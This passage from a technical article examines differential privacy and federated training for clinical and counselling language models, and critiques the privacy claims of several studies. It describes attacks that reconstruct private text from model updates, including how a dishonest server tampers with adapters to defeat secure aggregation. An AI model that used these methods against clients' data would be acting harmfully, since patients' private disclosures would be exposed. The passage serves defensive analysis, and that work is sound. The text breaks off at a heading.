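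Real attacks usually fall far short of these ceilings. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) reports attack AUCs of about 0.5 at ε = 6, where the ceiling is 0.998. A model trained at ε = 8 may well resist every known attack, but only testing can provide evidence of that, because the proof allows almost total identification.

### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a model with DP is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. A gradient has one number for each trainable weight, which shows how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. At each step, the software does the following:

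1. It draws a random batch of about $B$ examples.
2. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example.
3. It clips the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a fixed bound $C$ to length $C$.
4. It sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise and divides by $B$.
5. It moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, according to this noisy average.

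Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, give formulas for the third and fourth steps, which combine into

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, z^2C^2 I)\right)$$

The number $z$, called the noise multiplier, sets the strength of the noise relative to the clipping bound.

Suppose $C$ is 1, and the teacher's transcript has a gradient of length 5 because the model predicted "Daniel" and the boatyard fire badly. Clipping shortens that gradient to length 1 and leaves a routine session's gradient of length 0.6 unchanged. Neither can now move the sum by more than 1, and with $z = 1$ the noise in any direction is typically about that large.

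Without clipping, a single text with a huge gradient could stand out above any fixed amount of noise. The noise is still needed because clipping limits the size of each contribution but leaves it exact.

Clipping makes training slower and increases its memory use, because DP-SGD needs the length of each example's gradient, while ordinary training needs only the total gradient of a batch. In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, Ullah, Aketi and Gupta (2026) explain that the extra memory used by current fast methods grows with the square of the text's length, up to the square of the model's width. This is a problem for transcripts of whole therapy sessions. Their method uses a randomised calculation to estimate the gradient lengths, and it matched the usual accuracy on long texts with less memory. Dufour and Duncan's clinical model took about three hours to train without DP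 and five to ten hours with it.

### Adding up the privacy loss

Each training step gives away a little information, and a developer has to report the total. For Gaussian noise, a convenient measure of the loss from one release is

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the most that one unit of data can change the released quantity and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. In DP-SGD, $\Delta = C$ and $\sigma = zC$, so each step costs $1/(2z^2)$. The developer sums $\rho$ over all releases and converts the total:

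$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Suppose the noise is 20 times as large as $\Delta$, and $\delta$ is $10^{-5}$. One release has a $\rho$ of 0.00125 and an ε of 0.24. A hundred releases have a total $\rho$ of 0.125 and an ε of about 2.5. Adding up the hundred values of ε would give 24, so adding up the values of $\rho$ and converting the total to ε lets the developer use much less noise for the same guarantee.

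This calculation assumes that the teacher's transcript is in every batch. If the software draws batches at random, the privacy loss is smaller because an attacker doesn't know which steps used her transcript. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), on the phone keyboard SwiftKey, describes the total privacy loss as growing with $q\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of steps and $q$ is the share of the data in each batch.

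The reduction can be very large. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with one billion weights, which its developers trained with DP from the start on 13 trillion tokens. They used a noise multiplier of only 0.61 for 100,000 steps. If one text had been in every batch, the formulas above would give an ε of more than 130,000. But each batch contained only about one in 25,000 texts, and the developers calculated an ε of no more than 2.

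A published ε can be too low if the model was not trained the way the calculation assumes. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) calculated ε as if they had sampled the data randomly, but they shuffled it because that was faster. They warn that shuffling can give weaker privacy and that nobody should use this shortcut to report guarantees for sensitive data. They also point out that developers commonly tune the clipping bound on the private data without counting what this reveals.

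The total ε must include every stage of training that uses the data. *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) trained a medical chatbot to imitate doctors' replies, trained a second model to score replies, and used those scores to improve the chatbot. All three stages used the same conversations, so the chatbot's ε is the sum of three budgets.

### Forty sessions from one person

If the developer protects each of the teacher's 40 sessions at ε = 1 with $\delta = 0$, the combined bound is ε = 40. This bound allows her sessions to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to $e^{40}$, which is more than $10^{17}$, so it does not protect her.

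The standard conversion is even worse when $\delta$ is positive. For $k$ records from one person, it raises the budget to $k\varepsilon$ and multiplies $\delta$ by $(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$. If $\varepsilon$ starts at 1 and $\delta$ at $10^{-5}$, $\delta$ passes 1 at the 13th session, and the guarantee becomes empty. Tracking $\rho$ gives a valid but weak guarantee. Forty sessions can move each release 40 times as far as one session, which multiplies $\rho$ by 1,600 and raises $\varepsilon$ from 1 to about 72 at the same $\delta$.

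These figures are for the worst case, in which all 40 sessions push the weights in the same direction. The brother's arrest may come close to that case, since it comes up in 30 of the sessions.

Published guarantees for language models are often record-level. VaultGemma's ε of 2 covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its developers used some documents up to seven times and counted each repeat as a separate unit, so the bound on ε for even a single page of text could be 14.

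#### Sampling and clipping whole people

There are two main ways to protect a person. The developer can cap the number of texts from each person, run ordinary DP-SGD and add enough extra noise to cover the cap. Alternatively, the software can sample people instead of texts. It averages the gradients of a few texts from each person in the batch, clips each average to length $C$ and then adds noise as before. The teacher's sessions together can then move the weights no further in one step than a single session from a client who came once. Different steps can use different sessions, so the developer also doesn't have to discard 35 of the teacher's 40 transcripts, as the five-text limit would require.

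Charles and colleagues made the first method more practical by proving a tighter bound. In their examples, ε grew almost in proportion to the number of texts per person, whereas it grew exponentially under the earlier conversion. Sampling whole people still worked better in most of their tests, particularly with a lot of computing power. But according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), none of the well-known DP training libraries offered that method ready to use. A developer had to carry user IDs through the training pipeline and rewrite how the software built batches and clipped gradients. This may be one reason the clinical studies below protect records instead of patients.

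Person-level training can work when there are enough people. Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 350 million weights on 136 million posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a programming forum. They did the same with articles from 8,759 news websites, treating each website as a user. In every setting they plotted, the fine-tuned model predicted new text better than the original model. The news result is less convincing because they calculated the noise as if there were ten times as many websites.

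Chua and colleagues measured how much DP reduced quality on the Enron emails, with each sender as the unit of privacy. They report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. With up to ten emails from each sender, GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 19.5 without DP, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1.

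Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, write that person-level DP guarantees that an attacker cannot learn whether someone's data were in the training set. This claim is too strong for the privacy budgets they used. Many of their experiments used ε = 4, at which an attack could in theory have an AUC of 0.982.

For person-level DP, the relevant size of a dataset is the number of people in it. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) treats the number of users as the data budget and assumes that each can supply unlimited text. A practice with 40 transcripts from each of 300 clients has 12,000 transcripts but a data budget of 300. An adapter trained on one person's history can't have strong person-level DP and still be personal, because strong DP would require it to come out almost the same without her data.

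### Measured costs on medical text

Dufour and Duncan provide the clearest clinical measurement. They used LoRA and 44,778 notes to train Llama models with one billion weights to assign diagnosis codes, chosen from the 50 most common, to hospital discharge summaries. The main score, F1, combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model finds, with a maximum of 1.

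| Training | F1 at ε = 2 | F1 at ε = 4 | F1 at ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Distillation from two DP models | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The score was 0.52 without DP, so direct DP training lowered it by 42% to 50%. An average note had 4.5 correct codes. Across the 50 codes, the model without DP made about five mistakes per note, and the DP-SGD model at ε = 6 made about twelve.

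Distillation recovered some of the lost performance. It first trained two larger models on the notes with DP, one to write artificial notes and the other to assign codes. It then trained the small model only on their output, which used no more of the privacy budget because processing the output of a DP model doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. But the two larger models had to split the budget, and at ε = 2, half was too little to train either well.

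Model size seems to have helped. With a privacy budget of 2, the larger model that assigned codes scored 0.28, compared with 0.26 for the small one. Ganesh and Charles, however, write that the noise problem gets worse as models grow. Training more weights adds more noise in total, but a larger pretrained model may need to learn less from the private notes. Dufour and Duncan also used LoRA, which trained only about 2.4 million of the larger model's three billion weights.

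These results are limited because the researchers cut each note to 512 tokens, about 17% of the average length, and ran each experiment once. The privacy guarantee also covered only individual notes, and protecting all of a person's notes together would probably reduce the model's performance more.

#### A medical chatbot

Bhujel's results look much better at first. He fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight Llama-3 model on conversations between doctors and patients, which are closer to counselling than discharge summaries are. Perplexity on the doctors' replies was 37.3 before fine-tuning, 20.0 after fine-tuning without DP, and between 24.3 and 25.3 after fine-tuning with DP at ε from 1 to 7. Measured by loss, the models trained with DP kept 62 to 68% of the improvement. Three language models also rated the replies from private fine-tuning at ε = 7 about as highly as those from ordinary fine-tuning.

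A test of medical knowledge gave a worse result. Bhujel asked the models 500 "yes", "no" or "maybe" questions about biomedical research. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, but the private models stayed at 53 to 55%. When the correct answer was "no", the ordinary model was right 53% of the time and the private ones only 5 to 13%.

Bhujel attributes this preference for "yes" to DP noise. But the original model already had the bias, since it was right on every "yes" question and on fewer than 1% of the "no" questions. Private training seems more likely to have failed to correct the bias than to have caused it. The private models had learned how doctors write but little that helped them answer the questions.

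Bhujel also concludes that a developer can choose a strict budget with little loss in performance, because the scores barely changed between ε = 1 and ε = 7. This may hold for tone and phrasing. But on the knowledge test, even the loosest budget gave no gain over the original model, so a stricter budget had no gain to reduce. The guarantee covers a single training example, which may be only part of a conversation.

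There is little evidence on mental-health text. *FedMentor* reports quality close to that of non-private training on three sets of social media posts, but it does not add up the privacy loss over the rounds of training, so its privacy budgets cannot be compared with the ones above.

### Rare cases and small datasets

Differential privacy makes rare cases hard to learn. Suppose a clinic has three patients with a rare disorder and trains a model with person-level DP at ε = 0.5. The bound for the three together is 1.5, so the model is at most $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times as likely to produce any given output about the disorder as a model trained without their records (ignoring $\delta$). If the right advice had a 1% chance of appearing without their records, it has at most a 4.5% chance with them. A better algorithm can't remove this limit, because a model that had clearly learned about the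 disorder would reveal that such patients were in the data.

Clipping adds to the problem because it shrinks the longest gradients most, and these tend to come from unusual cases, which the model predicts badly. In the diagnosis study, all the DP methods generally did worse on rarer codes, even though every code was among the 50 most common. The code for coronary artery disease, which appeared in about 11,000 notes, still had an F1 of 0.66 at ε = 6, compared with 0.78 without DP.

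*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* tested how often a fact must appear before a model learns it. The researchers trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per epoch, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even after 900 appearances of a fact across all epochs. The training set had only about 580 sentences, so the noise had a large effect. A larger dataset would probably lower these thresholds.

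A model that has not learned a fact may state a false one instead. In the same paper, GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, wrote encyclopedia articles before and after fine-tuning on real ones. For articles about AI, the original article supported 32.9% of the model's claims before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with DP, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The noise spread probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. A counselling model trained this way might confidently give the wrong dose of an uncommon medicine.

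Perplexity can hide this loss. On science articles, the model trained at ε = 16 often had a lower perplexity than the one trained without DP, yet it made more false claims. The encouraging perplexity of Bhujel's chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its medical statements are correct.

Noise harms training more on small datasets because it does not shrink with the number of clients. If a developer wants ε = 1 with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ after 100 steps and uses every client's data in every step, the formulas above require noise of about 49 times the clipping bound. In a practice with 300 clients, a pattern that 10% of them share can add at most 30 times the bound to the sum, which is less than the noise in a single step. In a service with 30,000 clients, the same 10% can add up to 3,000 times the bound, so the noise has little effect.

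Random sampling also helps the large service, because it can draw big batches that are still a small share of its data. VaultGemma's developers, for example, used about 518,000 texts per batch. A practice with 300 clients has to choose between tiny batches, in which noise dominates, and batches that include most of its clients, which get little benefit from sampling.

Even with Google's resources, differential privacy made VaultGemma much less useful. Its developers compare its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. It answered 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 40% for a non-private Google model of about the same size.

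### Risks that remain

DP limits what an attacker gains from one unit's presence in the training data, but the attacker can still learn a great deal in other ways. It does not guarantee that re-identification is impossible, which is what a software vendor promises in an example from NIST, the US standards agency.

A model may learn from thousands of other people that waking at four in the morning and avoiding friends often go with depression. If the teacher mentions both in an email, someone could use the model to infer that she is depressed. The inference would work just as well if she had never been a client, so DP does not limit it. In Ronaghi and colleagues' study of family doctors' notes, DP would limit how much better guesses work for patients in the training data than for patients outside it, but it would not stop guesses that work equally well for both.

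Facts that several people share also get weaker protection. If three clients talk about Daniel's arrest and each has person-level protection at ε = 1, the bound for the three together is ε = 3. An attack on what they all said could have an AUC of up to 0.95.

DP fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. VaultGemma's developers warn that the original model may already have memorised private text from the web, and that later DP training does not erase it. If the teacher once wrote about her panic attacks on a public forum, a clinic's DP fine-tuning does not protect that post.

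The clinic or company also still holds the transcripts. Its staff can read them, and DP does not stop it from selling them or using them to train a second model without noise. A thief who copies the database, as Kivimäki did at Vastaamo, gets the original words whether or not the developer trained the model with DP. Messages that clients send to the finished chatbot and notes in its memory store are also unprotected, because DP covers only the training data.

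## Federated training and what it leaves exposed

Federated learning lets clinics train one model together without copying their transcripts to a single place. Each clinic trains the model on its own transcripts and sends only model updates to a server. A participant, called a client, can be a clinic with hundreds of patients or a phone with one owner.

### One round of federated averaging

The usual method is federated averaging, or FedAvg. *FedMentalCare* (2025) combines it with LoRA to train models that analyse mental health, so the clients train and exchange only a small adapter. One round has four steps:

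1. The server broadcasts the current adapter to the clients, which already have the frozen model.
2. Each client trains the adapter on its own records, often for several epochs.
3. Each client uploads its new adapter.
4. The server averages the adapters, giving more weight to clients with more data, and uses the result to start the next round.

If client $i$ has $n_i$ of the $n$ training texts and returns the adapter $\theta_i$, the new shared adapter is

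$$\theta = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,\theta_i$$

Suppose three clinics have 300, 100 and 100 transcripts, and one number in the adapter starts at 0.10. Training moves it to 0.16 at the large clinic and to 0.08 at one of the small ones, and leaves it unchanged at the other. The average, weighted by number of transcripts, is 0.132, so the large clinic has the most influence.

The server usually averages LoRA's two matrices separately, which only approximates averaging their products, $BA$. If one client has $B = 2$ and $A = 1$ and an equally large client has $B = 0$ and $A = 3$, their products are 2 and 0, which average to 1. But averaging the matrices separately gives $B = 1$ and $A = 2$, whose product is 2.

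*FedMentalCare* presents federated training as a way to preserve privacy, but *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* points out that *FedMentalCare* includes no formal privacy mechanism. It protects the records only by leaving them where they are, and it still transmits model updates.

### What an update can reveal

A client computes its update from private text, and the update can contain enough information to reconstruct that text. Researchers call this gradient inversion. Suppose a layer of the model multiplies the vector $x_i$ for each token by a weight matrix $W$. The gradient for that matrix is

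$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_i g_i\, x_i^{\top}$$

where $g_i$ describes how the loss responds to the layer's output at token $i$. Every row of the gradient is therefore a mixture of the vectors for the tokens in the text. If a message has 20 tokens and each vector has 2,560 numbers, these mixtures span at most 20 of the 2,560 possible directions. The server knows the vector for every token in the vocabulary, so it can check whether the one for "Daniel" fits within those directions. A word that was not in the message will almost never fit.

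Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, used this property to attack Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with four billion weights. The attacker is a server that follows the training protocol and only studies what it receives. They measured success with ROUGE-1, a score for how many tokens the reconstruction and the original share. For 16-token passages from Wikipedia, the score was 98.8% when the update came from one passage and 92.2% when it came from eight.

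Longer texts are harder to separate once a client has mixed them into one gradient. In the strongest result for this case, *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reconstructed film reviews of up to 512 tokens from the gradients of a model with six billion weights. The attack first finds words that fit the gradient and builds candidate sentences from them. It then looks for a small set of candidates whose gradients add up to the observed one. With 16 reviews in one gradient, it scored 76.4 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which rewards recovering the right words in the right order, while the best earlier attack scored 31.6. The attack still recovered some meaningful text from a mixture of 128 reviews, so a clinic can't rely on large batches to hide individual messages.

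These results assume conditions that favour the attacker. The server sees gradients for the model's original weights, and *AEGIS* (2026) describes the standard assumption as one training step on one batch. In federated averaging, a client may take a hundred steps before it uploads anything. Li and Li report that their attack still recovers substantial information after several local epochs, but their main figures are for one step.

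The method used by Kalikman and colleagues also stops working on long texts, because almost any word fits as the number of tokens approaches the number of directions. A fifty-minute session has roughly 10,000 tokens, far more than Gemma's 2,560 directions. A short message to a support app is therefore much more exposed than a full session that the client processes in one step.

#### Updates to adapters

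LoRA makes reconstruction harder because its gradients span few directions. At rank 16, they span at most 16 in each matrix, too few to test every word of a long message. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) nevertheless reports reconstructing text from adapter updates, again with a server that follows the protocol. The attack adds a penalty that limits errors in directions the adapter's gradient does not cover. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for images, although its server first makes the clients train an extra component that helps the server locate parts of the picture.

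A dishonest server can do much more by tampering with the base model and adapter it sends out. In *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026), the tampering makes each column of one adapter matrix collect the gradient for the token at one chosen position. An adapter of rank 4 therefore reveals four tokens in each layer, or 16 across four layers. The attack reconstructed 16-token texts perfectly or nearly perfectly on three of the four main models tested. When a client mixed 64 texts into one update, the attack still recovered 42 to 52% of the tokens.

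Sixteen tokens are about enough to hold a sentence such as "I started drinking again and Mark thinks I'm at the gym." The attack needs only one training round. The tampered model is useless for its real task, so a clinic that checked its training loss might notice, but the tampering would probably go unnoticed on a phone that trains overnight while charging.

### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the total of the updates, so clients can hide their individual contributions from it. In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on secret random numbers, called masks. One client adds a mask to its update and the other subtracts the same mask, so all the masks cancel in the total. For a single weight and three clinics, this might look as follows:

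| Clinic | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +40 − 17 | 25 |
| B | 5 | −40 + 8 | −27 |
| C | −1 | +17 − 8 | 8 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Real secure aggregation protocols use cryptography to make each masked number look random, and they can still work when clients drop out. Secure aggregation would stop the server from examining the individual update from the teacher's clinic.

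How much secure aggregation helps depends on how many clients take part. If only two clinics take part, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. The total of a few small updates may also resemble the mixed gradients from which Li and Li recovered text. Kalikman and colleagues did not test their attack against secure aggregation.

A dishonest server can defeat the masks without breaking the cryptography. Sami and colleagues had it send the tampered adapter to one client and an adapter full of zeros to everyone else. The other clients then produced gradients of zero, so the total was the target's update. With 100 clients contributing to the total, the attack recovered every token of 16-token texts and about 80% of the tokens in 32-token texts. The clients could block this version of the attack if, before training, they compared digital fingerprints of the models they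 received.

Secure aggregation also does not limit what the sum of the clients' updates contains. If the shared adapter learns Daniel's name from that sum, every client receives the adapter in the next round.

### Noise from the clients or from the server

To make federated learning differentially private, each client can clip its update to a maximum length $C$, and either the server or the clients can add noise. Suppose there are $N$ clients and the privacy calculation calls for noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the server adds the noise once, to the total, the noise in the average has standard deviation $\sigma/N$. If every client adds its own noise before uploading, the separate noises partly cancel, and the standard deviation in the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$.

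With $N$ clients, noise added by each client is $\sqrt{N}$ times as large in the average as noise added by the server, or about three times for ten clinics and 100 times for 10,000 phones. But adding noise on the client, called local differential privacy, protects clients from the server itself. Noise added by the server protects only against people who see the resulting models, because the server has already received the exact updates or, with secure aggregation, their exact total.

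Clients can avoid most of this loss of accuracy by combining the two defences. Each of the $N$ clients adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ and masks its update, so the server sees only the total, whose noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The privacy guarantee then depends on the masks working and on the other clients adding their noise. If half of the clients leave out their noise, the privacy loss $\rho$ doubles. If the masks fail, the server sees each update with only that client's noise, and $\rho$ is $N$ times the intended value.

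Adding noise to gradients without clipping them doesn't provide differential privacy. Kalikman and colleagues added noise of 0.001 to every number in the gradient, and their attack still scored 71.1% on a single passage, though only 19.4% on eight. They neither clipped the gradients nor calculated a privacy budget, although they describe the defence as differential privacy. In their test, fine-tuning accuracy held up until the noise exceeded 0.01. They did not run the attack at that level, so noise ten times as large might have protected the text with little loss of accuracy.

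Sami and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 1 failed to stop their attack, presumably because the tampered model produces very large gradients. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 1 stopped it. But clipping preserves an update's direction, and they did not try to adapt the attack, so clipping alone may be less reliable than this result suggests.

### What the finished model retains

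Federated learning changes where training happens, but the finished model can still memorise the clients' texts. If one clinic's notes repeat a paragraph about Daniel, its update makes the shared adapter more likely to reproduce that paragraph in every round. Averaging the update with those from other clinics weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Anyone who can use the finished model can then try extraction and membership inference, even if no one intercepted an update.

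*Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* provides direct evidence that federated training can leak information about the training data. In its privacy test, two clients with 100 dialogues each trained a counselling model called MindChat. Without differential privacy, a plain loss attack on the finished model had an AUC of 0.7374. The attack became more successful as training went on and then levelled off. Every client also receives the intermediate adapters, so a curious employee at one clinic could run such an attack after each round.

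### MindChat's stated budget

The full version of MindChat starts from Qwen3-8B. Ten clients train a rank-16 LoRA adapter for 100 rounds, with three local epochs per round. Every client clips its update to length 1, adds noise and uploads the result. The developers state a privacy budget of ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵.

MindChat scored well on counselling. With GPT-4o as the judge, it averaged 2.16 out of a possible 2.25, compared with 1.97 for the original Qwen3-8B. Human judges gave MindChat 1.75 and Qwen3-8B 1.27.

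The developers used three membership inference attacks to test how much the noise helped. One uses the loss, another (min-k) uses only the least probable tokens in a text, and the third adjusts for how well the text compresses. These are the AUCs for the version with two clients:

| Stated ε | Loss | Min-k | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7245 | 0.6945 | 0.5672 |
| 3 | 0.7186 | 0.6864 | 0.5646 |
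| 5 | 0.7254 | 0.6972 | 0.5675 |
| 7 | 0.7246 | 0.6929 | 0.5666 |
| No DP | 0.7374 | 0.6920 | 0.5712 |

Under the min-k attack, three of the four private models had a higher AUC than the model without noise, which contradicts the developers' conclusion that the private models were consistently harder to attack. Under the loss attack, differential privacy lowered the AUC by only 0.012 to 0.019. If each dialogue counts once, the test has 200 members and 200 non-members, and the standard error of a single AUC is about 0.025. Using the same dialogues for every model makes the comparison more precise than that, but the effect is small at best. It also barely changes between ε = 1 and ε = 7, although the noise should differ by a factor of seven.

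#### Adding up 100 rounds

The developers set the noise with a standard formula for a single release:

$$\sigma = \frac{S\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $S$ is the most that the private data can change the update, which the paper sets to 1. The formula then gives a σ of about 4.85, which is enough for ε = 1 in one round. But each client uploads an update in all 100 rounds, and the paper describes no accounting for the total privacy loss. Over 100 rounds, the composition rule for Gaussian noise gives a total ε of about 12, and a tighter calculation gives 10.4. At either value, the ceiling on an attack's AUC is almost 1.

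The value of $S$ is also doubtful. Local differential privacy compares any two datasets a client might hold, and two updates of length 1 that point in opposite directions differ by 2, so $S$ should be 2. Correcting it quadruples the privacy loss and raises the total ε to about 28.

#### Noise that should have ruined the model

Even the stated noise is hard to reconcile with MindChat's good scores. If ten clients have equal weight, averaging reduces the noise on each number in the adapter from 4.85 to about 1.5. But an adapter of this rank has several million numbers, so an update of total length 1 typically changes each number by less than a thousandth.

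A model can tolerate large noise if it mostly affects directions that hardly matter, but here the noise enters both LoRA matrices, which are multiplied together. Each entry of the product $BA$ is a sum of 16 terms, so noise of 1.5 in both matrices would give it a typical size of about 9. The usual LoRA scaling for MindChat's settings would double that. Weights in a model like Qwen3-8B are typically a few hundredths, so after one round the noise would be hundreds of times larger than the weights it modifies, and the model should produce gibberish.

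The software most likely added much less noise than the formula specifies, which would also explain why the attack results hardly depend on ε. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that strong differential privacy barely reduces counselling quality.

It also involves no real patients. The ten clients are themes, such as depression and anxiety, and language models wrote the dialogues. A correct privacy budget would therefore have hidden the contribution of a whole theme rather than a patient's. The results don't show how the method would perform with clinics whose patients differ in how much they say and how often they come.

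### FedMentor's missing clipping

*FedMentor* uses three collections of real Reddit posts, about stress, feelings of being a burden or not belonging, and general wellness. Each collection has between 3,281 and 3,553 posts and acts as one client. The developers set a stricter privacy budget for more sensitive material, with ε = 0.5 for the posts about burden and belonging, 1.5 for wellness and 2 for stress. After each of eight rounds, the clients add noise to their adapters and the server averages them.

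Neither the published algorithm nor the setups in the appendices clip the updates. This undermines the privacy guarantee, because no fixed amount of noise gives a finite ε unless the size of each update is limited.

*FedMentor* adds noise that can hide only very small updates. The noise has a standard deviation of between 0.004/ε and 0.012/ε, depending on the layer and the matrix. By the formula that MindChat's developers used, with δ = 10⁻⁵, even the largest of these values hides an update with a length of only about 0.0025. The smallest adapter takes up 16.56 megabytes, enough for at least four million numbers. If training changed each of them by just 0.0001, the update would have a length of 0.2, about 80 times more than the noise can hide.

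The server also reduces the noise by a fifth whenever a quality measure falls below a threshold. This causes two problems:

- Less noise means weaker privacy. Each reduction by itself multiplies the privacy loss $\rho$ of a round by about 1.56, and the total must include this.
- The decision can itself leak information. The clients send the server a quality signal along with their adapters. If they calculate it from private posts without adding noise, the posts influence the noise level, and anyone who can see that level learns something about them.

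A developer may adjust the noise during training if the decision is based only on public data or results that are already private, and if the privacy calculation includes every round at its actual noise level. *FedMentor* lowers each client's privacy budget by a tenth after every round, which raises the noise again, but this does not undo what earlier rounds have revealed.

Even with proper clipping, the total privacy loss across rounds would still need to be calculated. With the same ε in every round and δ = 10⁻⁵, eight rounds at ε = 0.5 give a total ε of about 1.4, and eight rounds at ε = 2 give about 6.3. The developers acknowledge that they did not calculate a total and ran no privacy attacks.

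#### Small differences in quality

*FedMentor* reports quality close to that of federated training without noise. After fine-tuning on the stress posts, for example, one model with 0.6 billion weights had a ROUGE-L score of 3.78 with noise and 3.81 without it. But the same model scored 9.30 after ordinary training on the pooled data. The federated version without noise also scored 3.78 in the test that used instructions alone. Federated training seems to have taught this model little, so the noise had hardly any improvement to remove.

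Other results suggest that the stated budgets do not explain the differences between runs. In one table, 97.33% of a model's outputs were safe in one run and 75.33% in another, although both runs used the same three budgets. In another table, the 0.6-billion-weight model scores the same on safety, relevance and similarity to the reference replies whether the most sensitive client's ε is 0.1, 0.5 or 1. A tenfold change in that client's noise would normally change at least one of these scores. The evidence that privacy noise made the models safer is therefore weak, especially where the gain was only two percentage points.

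### What a sound design would specify

For clinics, the design should protect one patient together with all of her sessions. Protecting a whole clinic would also cover her, but the model would then have to be almost the same whether or not that clinic took part. Ten clinics are too few for this, because a total ε of 1 over 100 rounds requires noise of about 49 times the clipping bound, while their updates can add up to at most ten times the bound.

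Suppose instead that each of the ten clinics has 300 patients. In every round, each clinic computes one update per patient, clips each update and adds them up. A pattern shared by 10% of all patients can then contribute up to 300 times the clipping bound. If each clinic adds the full noise for its own patients, the total noise is about 155 times the bound. The pattern now stands out from the noise, which it could not do in a single practice of 300 patients. Each clinic's patients also keep protection that does not depend on the server or the other clinics.

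With phones, each client usually corresponds to one person, so clipping the phone's whole update gives person-level protection. With 10,000 phones, a pattern shared by 10% of owners can contribute 1,000 times the clipping bound. If every phone added the full noise of 49 times the bound, the total noise would be 4,900 times the bound, which would hide the pattern. With secure aggregation, each phone can add about 0.49 times the bound instead, for a total of 49. This requires a minimum number of phones in each round and enough noise to allow for phones that drop out.

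Developers would need to settle several other points before training starts:

| Decision | What the design should state |
|---|---|
| Total budget | ε and δ for the whole of training, with the number of rounds and the method of adding them up |
| Model checks | How clients verify that the base model is genuine and that they all received the same adapter |
| Quality checks | Public or synthetic test data, or a share of the privacy budget for tests on private data |
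| Stopping rule | Training ends when the budget runs out, even if quality is still poor |
| Tests of the result | Extraction and membership inference attacks on the finished model |

The design should also allow for people who appear at more than one client. If the teacher sees therapists at two clinics, neither clinic can tell that the other has her records unless they compare identifiers. When each clinic adds the full amount of noise separately, her total privacy loss $\rho$ doubles and her ε rises from 1 to about 1.4. The developer should state how many clinics per patient the guarantee assumes.

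## Adapters and memories kept for a single user

A woman might tell a companion app that she has started drinking again and is hiding it from someone who thinks she is at the gym. The operator can personalise her chatbot by training a private adapter on her messages, or by saving a note about the drinking and adding it to later prompts.

A user's message can leak before it is used to train an adapter or saved as a memory. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbot platforms, including some for health questions. It found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine sent users' exact prompts.

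### Training a private adapter

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained personal adapters in two stages. It first fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight Llama-2 on other people's data so that the model could do the task. It then froze the model and trained a new LoRA adapter on one user's history. The woman's history would include the message about drinking.

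For each task, the researchers tested personalisation on the 100 users with the longest histories. When the model tagged films, its accuracy was 47.8% without personalisation, 58.7% when the prompt included one retrieved item from the user's history, 60.0% with an adapter, and 62.6% with both. The adapter also depended less on finding a relevant item. In a task about citations, keeping only the least relevant parts of each history cut accuracy with retrieval from 65.9% to 62.6%, while accuracy with the adapter stayed at 68.3%. Adapters therefore seem well suited to learning habits, though a written note is a more direct way to keep a single fact.

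Her message may also end up outside her own adapter. *PLUME* (2026) describes a version of the method whose first stage trains a shared adapter on every user's history. It also warns that separately trained adapters often overfit (fit their training examples too closely), which makes memorisation more likely.

*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* avoids training on each user separately. A second network generates a user's adapter in one pass from a text profile, which combines a summary of the user's history with their most relevant past messages. The user's exact words may influence this adapter less than a separately trained one, but the system must first produce a readable profile of the user.

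### What a stolen adapter could reveal

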